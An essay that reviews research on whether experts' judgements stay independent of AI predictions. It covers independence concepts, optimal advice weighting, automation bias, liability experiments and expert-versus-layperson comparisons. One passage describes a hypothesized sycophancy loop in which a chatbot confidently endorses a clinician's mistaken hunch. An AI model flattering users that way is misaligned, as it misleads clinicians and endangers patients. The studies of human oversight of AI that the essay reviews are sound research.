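# Do experts judge independently of AI predictions? The assumption and its effect on measuring AI influence

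## What it means for an expert's judgement to be independent of an AI prediction

Professionals now often judge a question while looking at an AI system's answer to it. Radiologists read X-rays alongside a computed probability of disease, and military analysts identify targets with software that proposes an identification. Many studies of such work, and many arrangements for supervising it, assume that the professional's judgement stays largely independent of the AI's answer. This assumption is hard to test until "independent" is defined, because the word can mean several things, and evidence that a judgement is independent in one sense may not show that it is independent in another.

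A radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and, from the image alone, puts the chance of disease at 40%. She then sees an AI system's figure of 80% and reports 60%. Her 40% is her initial judgement and her 60% is her final judgement. The 80% is the AI prediction, a term for any answer, estimate, diagnosis or recommendation that an AI system gives on the question a person must judge. Once she has seen it, it is also AI advice. The 40% is also her baseline, the judgement she gives, or would give, without AI. If the hospital's software shows the AI figure together with the image, she never forms an initial judgement, but she still has a baseline, which anyone measuring the AI's influence has to estimate.

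Susceptibility is how far her judgement moves towards the prediction once she sees it, which here is 20 points, or half the distance. Deference is stronger, and means replacing her own judgement with the AI's, whether or not the AI is right. She would have deferred if she had reported 80% simply because the screen showed 80%.

Moving towards the AI's prediction can be reasonable. Suppose that half of such patients have the disease and that the AI's evidence is entirely separate from hers. Her 40% is odds of 2 to 3 and the AI's 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying them gives 8 to 3, or about 73%, so in this case her move to 60% was too small. If the AI is relying on the same shadow in the same image, its prediction adds much less, and 60% may be too high.

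In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists used a slider to give probabilities of disease, sometimes with an AI system's probabilities in view and sometimes without. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%. In the model that best fitted the data, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and mistakenly treated it as separate evidence, even though they and the AI were reading the same X-ray.

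### Three senses of independence

A particular judgement is causally independent of an AI prediction if the expert would have made the same judgement had the prediction not existed. The radiologist's judgement above fails this test. Error independence holds across a set of cases if the expert is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the AI is wrong. Low susceptibility is an expert's tendency to change their judgement only a little when shown a prediction.

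The easiest mistake is to infer error independence from causal independence. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013), a philosophical paper on the wisdom of crowds, shows why this inference fails, using the example of jurors who never influence one another but who all see more good in a defendant when the sun is out. Even among innocent defendants, one juror's "innocent" verdict is evidence that the sun is out, so it raises the probability that another juror will also say "innocent". Similarly, two radiologists who have never met can share errors because they learned from the same teaching cases, and a radiologist and an AI system can share errors if radiologists labelled the system's training data.

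Software engineers found decades ago that programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. To make software more reliable, separate teams can each write a version of a program, and the majority answer is used. This works best if versions written independently also fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1985), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, collected 27 versions, written separately at two universities from one specification, and ran a million tests on them. Each version was extremely reliable alone, but more than one version failed on substantially more tests than would be expected if their failures were independent.

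In an invented example, a reader and an AI each misread 10 of the same 100 scans. If their errors are independent, they will both misread about one scan, so the reader will correctly read about nine of the ten that the AI misreads. If they share six errors, she will correctly read only four. She never sees the AI's output in either case. A hospital that hides the AI's answers from her has therefore secured causal independence, but it may still have a much weaker check on the AI than it expects.

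Error independence can also hold without causal independence, though the example is a little more contrived. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 scans, and seeing its answers leads the reader to re-examine several scans and change her mind. She is then wrong on 2 of the 20 scans the AI got wrong and 8 of the 80 it got right. Her error rate is 10% in both groups, so her errors are independent of the AI's, even though some of her answers would have been different without it.

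An expert's susceptibility to AI predictions is also separate from whether a particular judgement is causally independent of them. A trainee who would accept almost any AI prediction still gives a causally independent reading when the system is down. A senior colleague whose estimate moves only from 49% to 51% has low susceptibility, but if the clinic orders a follow-up scan above 50%, the AI has changed the patient's care.

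### Why agreement is not evidence of influence

Experts and AI systems would often agree even if neither influenced the other. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that competent people's opinions correlate because the truth affects all of them. In the example where a reader and an AI each give yes-or-no answers on 100 scans and get 10 wrong, they agree on about 82 scans if their errors are independent. Both are right on 81 of these and both are wrong on one. If they share six errors, they agree on 92. An observer who knew only that they agreed on 92 scans might well conclude that the reader was copying the AI.

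The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues show the same thing in real data. When they read scans without seeing the AI's predictions, they gave higher probabilities of disease on scans where the AI's prediction was also higher. This held both among patients with the disease and among patients without it, so disease status alone cannot explain it. Presumably the radiologists and the AI were responding to the same features of the image.

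Disagreement also doesn't show that the AI had no influence. The radiologist who reports 60% still differs from the AI by 20 points, even though she has moved 20 points towards it. Without her baseline, we can't distinguish her from a colleague who would have said 60% without seeing the AI's prediction.

### The assumption in its strong and weak forms

The assumption has a strong form, that AI predictions do not move experts' judgements at all, and a weak form, that they move experts less than laypeople, who lack training and practice in the kind of question at issue. The weak form is much easier to believe, but arguing for it does not justify using the strong form. If laypeople move 30 points and experts move 20, the weak form is true, but the experts' judgements are still not causally independent of the AI prediction.

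Some research explicitly assumes the strong form of independence. In "learning to defer" methods, an algorithm decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person without sharing what it has computed. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) observes that these methods treat the human's way of deciding as fixed and leave out any change of belief that the AI's information might cause. That is fairly reasonable if the person never sees the AI's answer, but much less so if she does. Even without seeing the answer, a doctor who knows that she receives only the cases the software could not settle has learned something about each of them.

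The strong form also matters, though less visibly, when researchers score an AI system against experts' answers. If the experts could see the AI's predictions when they answered, the score partly measures the AI against itself. Agarwal and colleagues did not need to assume the strong form here, because the answer they treated as correct came from five other radiologists who worked from the X-ray and the patient's clinical history. In oversight, an institution assumes the strong form when it counts an expert's signature under an AI recommendation as a second opinion. It needs error independence as well, because an expert who ignores the AI but makes the same mistakes will sign off on them.

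Using evidence about the general public to draw conclusions about professionals relies on the weak form of the assumption. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, ran most of their experiments on more than 1,100 crowdworkers. They thought it unclear how well the results would carry over to experts, so they added a group of 37 dermatologists. Treating the amount that crowdworkers changed their answers as an upper limit for doctors is safe only if the weak form is true. Oversight arrangements also rely on the weak form when they put a trained person in charge to guard against over-reliance.

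Some recent work treats the weak form as close to settled. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that experts tend to discount even superior recommendations, while novices tend to follow poor ones. This is only partly to experts' credit, because someone who moves less towards all advice also moves less towards good advice. Other work leaves the direction open. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared cadets at the United States Military Academy with similar members of the public. They set out two opposite hypotheses, one that the cadets would over-rely on automated advice more than the public and one that they would over-rely on it less.

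### The standard advice experiment

Most direct evidence on susceptibility comes from one design, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant judges a case, sees advice, and judges the same case again. Researchers measure how far the second answer moves towards the advice, usually as a fraction of the distance between the first answer and the advice. This fraction is called weight on advice.

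In a study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, for example, each crowdworker answered 32 questions of one type, such as which of two periods a painting came from. They answered on a slider running from certainty in one option to certainty in the other. After answering, the participant saw advice and could move the slider. A bonus rewarded accuracy both before and after the advice, which gave participants a reason to take the first answer seriously. They got no feedback on individual questions, so they couldn't learn how good the advice was during the task. To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers gave everyone advice from the same pool but told one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from people. Across four types of question, participants who were told the advice came from an AI shifted their answers noticeably in 34% to 55% of responses.

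Comparing each person's answers with and without AI uses her as her own baseline, which is a great advantage over counting agreements. But people sometimes change an answer just because they have looked twice. Agarwal and colleagues had some radiologists read fifty patients first without AI and then with it, and they acknowledge that this cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of a second reading. For another group, they left at least two weeks between readings of the same patient and varied the order in which the AI appeared.

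The content of the advice also matters. In the first two of three experiments in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021), participants estimated the number of people in a photograph, and the advice was always the correct number. Participants who moved towards that number were using the advice, but these experiments could not show whether they would have followed a wrong number as readily. In the third experiment, the advice was double the true number on half of the questions, and participants gave it less weight.

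### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The worry that people follow machines too readily began in aviation. Psychologists in that field, including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, studied what they called automation bias, which means following automated advice without checking it enough, and so repeating its errors. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, from errors of commission, when they follow a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence.

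In one of her experiments, 80 students carried out simulated flight tasks, half of them with a monitoring aid. The aided students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid gave no alert for six of the 100 events, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, against 0.18 for students with no aid. On six other events, the aid gave a directive that the other instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Overestimating the aid's reliability does not explain these errors, since the students put it at about 81% when it was 94%. They still gave more correct responses overall than the unaided students, about 89 against 84, so a tool can raise average performance and still cause new errors.

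Those were students, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, reported complacency about automation in experts as well as novices, and found that simple practice did not overcome it. Similar cases have since appeared with clinical decision aids. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI ratings. When the AI was wrong, even the very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

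The opposite worry, that experts resist using algorithms, is older. Larkin, Drummond and Árvai, in *Paging Dr. JARVIS!*, trace it to work by Paul Meehl in 1954 and by Robyn Dawes and colleagues in 1989, which found that statistical rules generally predict more accurately than individual experts and that experts tend to resist using them. Bogert and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies that found algorithms to be 10% more accurate on average. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion, the rejection of algorithmic advice even when it is demonstrably better than the human alternative. Their participants lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make mistakes. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the reverse, algorithm appreciation, for simple forecasting questions.

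Rejecting a machine's output can be as deadly as following it. When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew overrode it, according to Kahn and colleagues. The same people can make both mistakes. Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the experiment with 227 radiologists, told Radiology Today that radiologists working with AI sometimes defer to it too much and sometimes discount its valid findings.

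## Why experts might resist an AI's opinion, and why they might not

There are several reasons to expect experts to resist AI advice. Their judgements are better to begin with, so they have less to gain from the AI. They know enough to notice its mistakes and ignore what is irrelevant. They are also confident, and they are accountable for the outcome. Most of these arguments are partly right, but they support less resistance than people tend to assume, and some of the same facts also give experts reasons to defer to the AI.

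### How far should an expert move?

Imagine that someone estimates a child's age in months from an X-ray of the hand, then sees an AI's estimate, and wants only to end up as close to the truth as possible. Let σ_h be the typical error of the person's initial estimate (strictly, its standard deviation) and σ_a the typical error of the AI's, and suppose that neither tends to be too high or too low. Let w be the weight on advice, the fraction of the way to the AI's estimate that the person moves. If the two errors are independent, the average squared error of the final estimate is

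(1 − w)²σ_h² + w²σ_a²

Raising w shrinks the first term and inflates the second. The sum is smallest when

w = σ_h² / (σ_h² + σ_a²)

Suppose a layperson's estimates are typically off by 20 months, an expert's by 10 and the AI's by 10. The layperson's best weight on the AI is 400/500, or 0.8, and the expert's is 100/200, or 0.5. This is a good argument for the weak form of the assumption, and it doesn't require the expert to have any special skill at judging AI. Even if she knows only the system's average error, she should move less than the layperson because her own estimates are better. But the argument doesn't support the strong form. The best weight is zero only if the expert never errs or the AI's answers are worthless, and in this example she should still move halfway to the AI's answer.

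The argument also weakens as AI improves. If the AI's typical error falls to 5 months, the expert's best weight rises to 100/125, or 0.8, while the layperson's rises only to about 0.94. The expert's best weight is now the same as the layperson's was with the older system, because only the ratio of the two errors matters. An experiment that found a wide gap between experts and laypeople a few years ago may therefore be a poor guide to the gap today, at least if people respond to accuracy as they should.

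They may not, because people can act only on how accurate they believe the AI to be. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants forecast share prices and could buy forecasts from one of three sources: an algorithm, professional analysts or students. They were willing to pay most for the algorithm's forecasts and relied on them as heavily as on the analysts', although the algorithm's were the worst of the three in the first experiment. These participants were not professional forecasters, but experts can also misjudge an AI's accuracy. An expert who last tried such a tool when its error was 10 months will give it a weight of 0.5, even if its error is now 5 months and a weight of 0.8 would be better.

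### When the expert and the AI make the same mistakes

The formula above assumes independent errors, which is often unrealistic when both judges look at the same image. Let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. The best weight on the AI is then

w = (σ_h² − ρσ_hσ_a) / (σ_h² + σ_a² − 2ρσ_hσ_a)

The result comes from Bates and Granger's 1969 work on combining forecasts, and *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) explores its odder consequences. If the expert's error is 10, the AI's is 5, and the correlation between them is 0.5, the numerator is 100 − 25 and the denominator is 100 + 25 − 50. Both equal 75, so the best weight on the AI's estimate is 1, which means the expert should report that estimate and drop her own.

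The expert's estimate contains information, but it should get no weight when combined with the AI's. One way to see why is to model each judge, as Amin and colleagues do, as averaging a set of equally informative clues, so that more clues mean a smaller error. In that model, errors of 10 for the expert and 5 for the AI, with a correlation of 0.5, mean that the AI has all of the expert's clues and three others for each one of hers, so its answer already includes whatever she could add.

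If the correlation is higher still, the best weight on the AI's estimate goes above 1. At a correlation of 0.7 it is about 1.18, which puts the best final estimate beyond the AI's, on the side away from the expert's. Both judges are then probably wrong in the same direction, with the less accurate one further from the truth, so the gap between them shows which way to adjust. Radchenko and colleagues warn that the best weights in this range are unstable, and a small mistake about the correlation can change them a lot. In practice, hardly anyone knows the correlation well enough to try this.

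Shared errors push the best weight towards whichever judge is more accurate, which isn't always the AI. If the expert's error is 5 and the AI's is 10, with the same correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the AI is 0. If both are equally accurate, it is 0.5 whatever the correlation, unless their errors are perfectly correlated. A radiologist was therefore right to ignore software that detected the same things in an X-ray as she did, but less accurately. If her successor works with a better system, the same overlap may be a reason to defer to it.

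An expert who overlooks the overlap can be less accurate after seeing the AI's answer than before. If the more accurate expert, with a typical error of 5, mistakenly treats the AI's answer as independent evidence and gives it a weight of only 0.2, her typical error rises to about 5.3. Amin and colleagues show that this can happen over a range of AI accuracy, in which it would be better to hide the AI's answer until the system improves. The radiologists Agarwal and colleagues studied overlooked the same kind of overlap.

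When the AI has separate evidence, even a very good expert may need to revise their opinion a lot, and revising it only a little can be a serious mistake. Amin and colleagues describe a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and each wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If the doctor diagnoses the disease, the probability that the patient has it is still only 6.5%, because false alarms far outnumber real cases. If the AI, working from different evidence, flags the same patient, the probability rises to 83.1%.

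### Noticing errors and ignoring irrelevant cues

These calculations assume the expert knows only the AI's average accuracy, but she can also examine the case herself. A radiologist may recognise that a "nodule" the AI has marked on a chest X-ray is the shadow of a nipple, and disregard that answer while still relying on the AI in other cases. This is probably what most people mean when they say an expert will keep an AI in check.

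There is decent evidence that experts have some of this ability. *EduPanel* (2026) reports an experiment in which experts rated videos of teaching with help from an AI judge. The researchers had deliberately made some of the AI's ratings wrong. The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 for these planted errors and 3.85 for correct ratings. Given one planted error and one correct rating, there was a 77% chance that an expert would agree less with the error. But the experts detected only 29% of errors that were two points out and 55% of the largest errors, which were four points out.

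Clinicians do better at correcting notes drafted by speech-recognition software. *For the record*, a review of such tools, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Omissions were harder to find than false statements because the reader has to notice that something is missing. Presumably it helped that many of the reviewers had been at the consultation and could remember what was said, whereas an expert judging an X-ray has no comparable memory of the right answer.

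A related argument is that experts filter out irrelevant information better than novices do. If so, they should easily ignore an AI label that carries no information. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. In their first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. For each patient, they decided whether to give an unproven drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

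The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. In a second experiment, with 118 doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

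One problem is that following the label leaves a doctor with little evidence that could show it is wrong. If she treats 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, she has only three untreated ones to compare them with. She sees most of her patients get better but can hardly tell how many would have recovered without treatment.

An earlier version of the experiment with ordinary internet users produced the same pattern, but the new one had no lay group, so it can't show whether the AI influences doctors less than laypeople. It is also debatable whether these doctors were experts on the question, since nobody has experience of an invented disease. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been reasonable for someone who knew nothing about the illness. That is a fair defence of the doctors' early treatment decisions, but a weaker one of their final ratings, which they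 gave after seeing 60 outcomes.

### Competence and overconfidence

Confidence makes people move less towards advice, whether or not their confidence is justified. *The Model Mastery Lifecycle* (2024) describes how experts defend their right to overrule a model. They say that the model may work well in general but they know when it is wrong, or that they know their own patients better than any model could. This is sometimes true, particularly in unusual cases that the model's designers did not prepare it for. But an expert may not know when she is the better judge, and if she overrules the model in the wrong cases, the overall results will be worse than if she had never overruled it.

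Experts therefore resist AI opinions in two different ways. A competent expert rejects a particular answer because she can see what is wrong with it, while an overconfident expert discounts all advice. Both keep their own answer when the AI is wrong. Their behavior differs only when the AI is right, because the overconfident expert still discounts its advice.

Suppose two radiologists each disagree with an AI on 20 scans, and that each radiologist was initially right on ten of them and the AI on the other ten. Both radiologists keep nine of their ten right answers. The competent one switches to the AI's answer on eight of the ten scans she got wrong, while the overconfident one switches on only one of hers. Researchers call the proportion of right answers kept the retention rate against wrong advice, and the proportion of wrong answers corrected the adoption rate for correct advice. Both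 radiologists have a retention rate of 90%, so an experiment that showed them only wrong advice would rate them as equally good supervisors of the AI. Over all 20 scans, the competent radiologist ends up with 17 right answers and the overconfident one with 10, the same number she had before seeing the AI's answers.

Some of the best-known evidence of expert resistance may not reflect distrust of AI in particular. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that the national security forecasters studied by Jennifer Logg and colleagues heavily discounted all advice, not just advice from algorithms. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial of diagnosis in which doctors with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access may have gained so little because they rejected GPT-4's good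 answers or because they failed to ask for them.

The same person can show both kinds of resistance. The teaching experts in *EduPanel* often recognised planted errors, but they rarely changed their ratings, and took up the AI's correct ratings in only 16% of instances. That figure probably overstates their resistance, because it is a share of all the AI's correct ratings, which would include those the expert already agreed with. Even so, experts gain little from being able to tell good advice from bad if they don't act on the good advice.

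People who move less towards an AI's opinion do not always trust the AI less. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI investment advice, participants with more investment expertise moved less towards the AI on every measure of behaviour but gave it higher ratings for moral trust. The analysis was exploratory and does not show whether they moved less because of their actual knowledge or because they believed they knew more.

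### Why experts might give way

The expert described so far has plenty of time, but many experts work through long lists of cases. Sánchez notes that vigilance declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Tiredness raises σ_h in the first formula. If the expert's typical error goes from 10 to 15 while the AI's stays at 10, her best weight on the AI rises from 0.5 to about 0.69, so it can be sensible to rely on it more in the last hour of a shift. But by then she is probably also worse at noticing its mistakes.

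When an AI produces finished work, an expert may also skip forming her own view. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. The doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, epocrates reports, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Eighty per cent said that the drafts reduced their mental workload. The tool is meant to do this, but a doctor who does not have to compose an answer may never form one of her own to compare with the draft.

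Professional training can encourage deference too. Vinas and colleagues point out that most doctors learn to work within established classifications, guidelines and protocols, and not to challenge them without a strong reason. This is usually wise, because the people who wrote the protocol had more data than any single doctor. Doctors may defer in the same way to an AI system that appears in the same hospital software and sorts patients into official-looking categories, even if no one has tested it as thoroughly.

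Experts may also come to trust an AI because they have good reason to. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* found that when an AI sometimes declined to answer, acceptance of the advice it did give increased more among people who considered themselves experts than among others. In the model with control variables, the effect on the odds of acceptance was nearly three times as large for the self-described experts. The result held, and grew, under a stricter definition of expertise. Perhaps such people are quicker to appreciate an AI that doesn't answer questions beyond its abilities. The result suggests that their resistance is partly a response to how the AI behaves, which its designers can change. However, a long run of good answers also gives an expert a reason to stop checking, which makes her less likely to catch the rare bad one.

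An explanation could help an expert find the flaw in an AI's reasoning, or it could make a wrong answer more convincing. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, with GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats or with no AI help. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. When the AI's diagnosis was wrong, they gave the same diagnosis about 30% of the time. Radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, gave the same diagnosis as the AI's first choice in 63% to 80% of cases where that choice was wrong.

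The comparison does not firmly show that lists mislead experts and step-by-step reasoning protects them, because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format. Its accuracy rates imply four wrong diagnoses out of 20 with step-by-step reasoning and seven with the list. A radiologist whose diagnosis matched GPT-4's could also have reached it independently. The gain in accuracy is more persuasive because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups on the same 20 cases.

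An expert's knowledge can make some errors harder to see. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) distinguished between explanations that faithfully reflect how a model reached its answer and explanations that match what a knowledgeable person would expect. Experts' trust correlated with the second quality, both in identifying butterflies and in diagnosing a collapsed lung. Checking an explanation against expectations is a reasonable way to catch an AI that relies on something absurd, such as a hospital's logo in the corner of the scan. It works much less well when the AI has learned the profession's own rules of thumb, because its mistakes will look like good practice.

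Chatbots complicate this further because what the expert tells them can affect their answers. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes a possible loop in which a clinician mentions a mistaken hunch, the model's reply confidently supports it, and the clinician takes the reply as confirmation. Her diagnosis doesn't change, so a standard advice experiment would record no influence. But she may be surer of a wrong answer and less likely to order the test that would correct it. This loop is still a hypothesis, based on separate findings about models and clinicians.

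### Answering for the outcome

The last argument for resistance is that experts bear responsibility. A radiologist who follows bad advice may lose a lawsuit, while a crowdworker loses only a small bonus, so the radiologist has good reason to check. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that Johns Hopkins researchers found people consistently held doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. But fear of blame makes people resist AI advice only if following it is riskier than rejecting it, and in medicine following it may well be safer.

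In an experiment published in NEJM AI in June 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in two imaginary malpractice cases, one about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and the other about one who missed an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether jurors learned its error rates. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that in the brain bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had found it. In the chest case, where the patient died of lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer and the radiologist had missed it.

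Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they knew how often the AI was wrong. When both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. Bernstein suggests that people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

In every version of these cases the radiologist had missed something real, so the experiment doesn't show how jurors would treat a doctor who made a mistake by following an AI. Two other studies tested this. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI's treatment recommendation and whose patient was then harmed. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate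 Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' views matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while US courts leave the decision to a jury.

The patient in the story had ovarian cancer, and the AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one. All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept a recommendation of the standard dose than to reject it. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, they rated accepting and rejecting it about equally reasonable. Some of the first result may just be a penalty for unusual treatment, because a doctor who rejects the standard dose has to give a non-standard one. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose avoids this problem. On a seven-point scale of reasonableness, US participants gave the unusual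 dose 5.16 if the AI had recommended it and 4.74 if the doctor had chosen it against the AI's advice. For the standard dose, the figures were 5.45 and 5.03. The AI's backing added about 0.4 points for both doses, even though the patient was harmed every time.

None of these experiments measured what doctors do when they fear being sued. But if radiologists expect jurors to behave like Bernstein's, they face more pressure to act on an AI's warning than to dismiss it. Dismissing a correct warning could get them sued, while acting on a false one mostly means an unnecessary scan for the patient. Bernstein worries that this will lead to more defensive medicine, with doctors ordering follow-up tests to protect themselves. A radiologist might put the chance of a bleed at 5% both before and after seeing the AI's warning, yet order the scan only because of the warning. Her decision would then depend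 on the AI even though her estimate was causally independent of it.

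## What experiments with both experts and laypeople have found

The most direct way to test the weak form of the assumption, that AI predictions change experts' judgments less than laypeople's, is to give both groups the same questions and advice and compare how much each group changes its answers. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) did this with 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 laypeople from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

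### Forecasters who discounted all advice

Each participant answered four questions, saw advice and answered again. One question asked for the weight of a person in a photograph. The others asked how likely it was that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that by the end of that year a North American or European government would impose sanctions over hacking, and that the United Kingdom would formally start to leave the EU before July 2017. Everyone saw the same advice, which was the average of many other people's answers. The researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, since taking an average is a simple algorithm.

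The security professionals gave the advice less weight than the laypeople did, by 0.6 of a standard deviation. That difference is substantial, but the groups overlap enough that a randomly chosen layperson would give the advice more weight than a randomly chosen professional only about two times in three. The professionals' weight on advice was below the usual level in research on advice, which is roughly 0.3. In an earlier experiment with the same photograph, 202 laypeople moved 45% of the way to the advice if they thought it came from an algorithm and 30% if they thought it came from people.

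The laypeople in the comparison with professionals also gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to advice labelled as a person's, while the professionals discounted both. The professionals may have been showing a stronger form of most people's tendency to give extra weight to their own judgment. In another of the team's experiments, 88% of participants preferred to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% preferred the algorithm's estimate to their own. Logg and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts.

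The professionals seem to have lost some accuracy by discounting the advice. The researchers measured the error of the three forecasts with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a confident forecast of the wrong outcome. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the laypeople were more accurate when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues attribute this difference to the professionals' failure to use the algorithm's advice.

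The evidence for this loss of accuracy is much weaker than the evidence for the difference in weight, because it depends on how three events turned out. Tesla fell short of the target, so the advice of 20% scored a very good 0.08. The UK started to leave the EU in time, so the advice of 54% scored 0.42. But the sanctions came on 29 December 2016, just before the deadline, so the advice of 12% scored a very poor 1.55. On average the advice scored 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 that answering 50% every time would have scored.

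A hypothetical forecaster starts at 60% for Tesla and 40% for the sanctions. If she moves 30% of the way to the advice, she scores 0.46 and 0.94, where lower is better. If she moves 60% of the way, she scores 0.26 and 1.18. Following the advice more closely helps her on the first question and hurts her slightly more on the second. If the sanctions had come three days later, it would have helped on both. The professionals' loss shows that discounting advice can reduce accuracy, but three forecasts are too few to show how much it usually does.

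It is also hard to know how much of the difference in the weight the two groups gave to advice comes from expertise. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, compared with about half of the laypeople, and the professionals were seven years older on average. They made forecasts at work only somewhat more often, averaging 3.7 on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), against 2.3 for the laypeople. The main test also pools all four questions, including one that asked participants to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph, which a career in national security doesn't help with. If the professionals resisted advice on that question as much as advice about sanctions, their knowledge can't be the reason.

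### Whether to use advice, and how much

An average weight on advice can also hide what people do on individual questions. Vodrahalli and colleagues had crowdworkers answer questions on a slider before and after seeing advice. The researchers suggest that people first decide whether to use the advice at all, and then how far to move their answer.

The researchers changed only the label on the advice, which said it came from either an AI or people. They counted an answer as changed if it moved by at least 3.5% of the slider's width. Participants changed their answers more often with the AI label when judging paintings, photographs of cities and people's incomes, but more often with the human label when judging whether a comment was sarcastic. This fits their beliefs about the tasks, since between 62% and 67% thought AI would do better than the average person on the first three, while 80% thought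 people would be better at spotting sarcasm. Among the answers that changed, the label had little effect on how much weight participants gave the advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues report a similar pattern of results for dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion. This does not mean that the dermatologists changed their judgments as much as the laypeople did, because the laypeople were judging paintings and sarcasm rather than lesions.

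The two-step model shows how an average can mislead. Suppose laypeople use an AI's advice in half of all cases and move 60% of the way towards it when they do, so their average weight is 0.3. If experts also move 60% of the way but use the advice in only a quarter of cases, their average is 0.15. The weak form is then true, but three quarters of the experts' judgements haven't moved at all, and the rest have moved as far as a layperson's would. A hospital that saw only the 0.15 might think the AI had shifted every judgement slightly. The averages that Logg and colleagues compared are equally consistent with professionals who moved far in a few cases and professionals who moved a little every time.

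### Diagnosing skin conditions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that uses a modern AI. It included 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians, but gave the two groups different questions. The work appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

Each layperson looked at 12 photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. The doctors also saw 12 photographs, but typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, starting with the most likely. Most cases showed one of four conditions: atopic dermatitis, pityriasis rosea, Lyme disease or a lymphoma of the skin. The AI was right on about 9.5 of the 12, on average.

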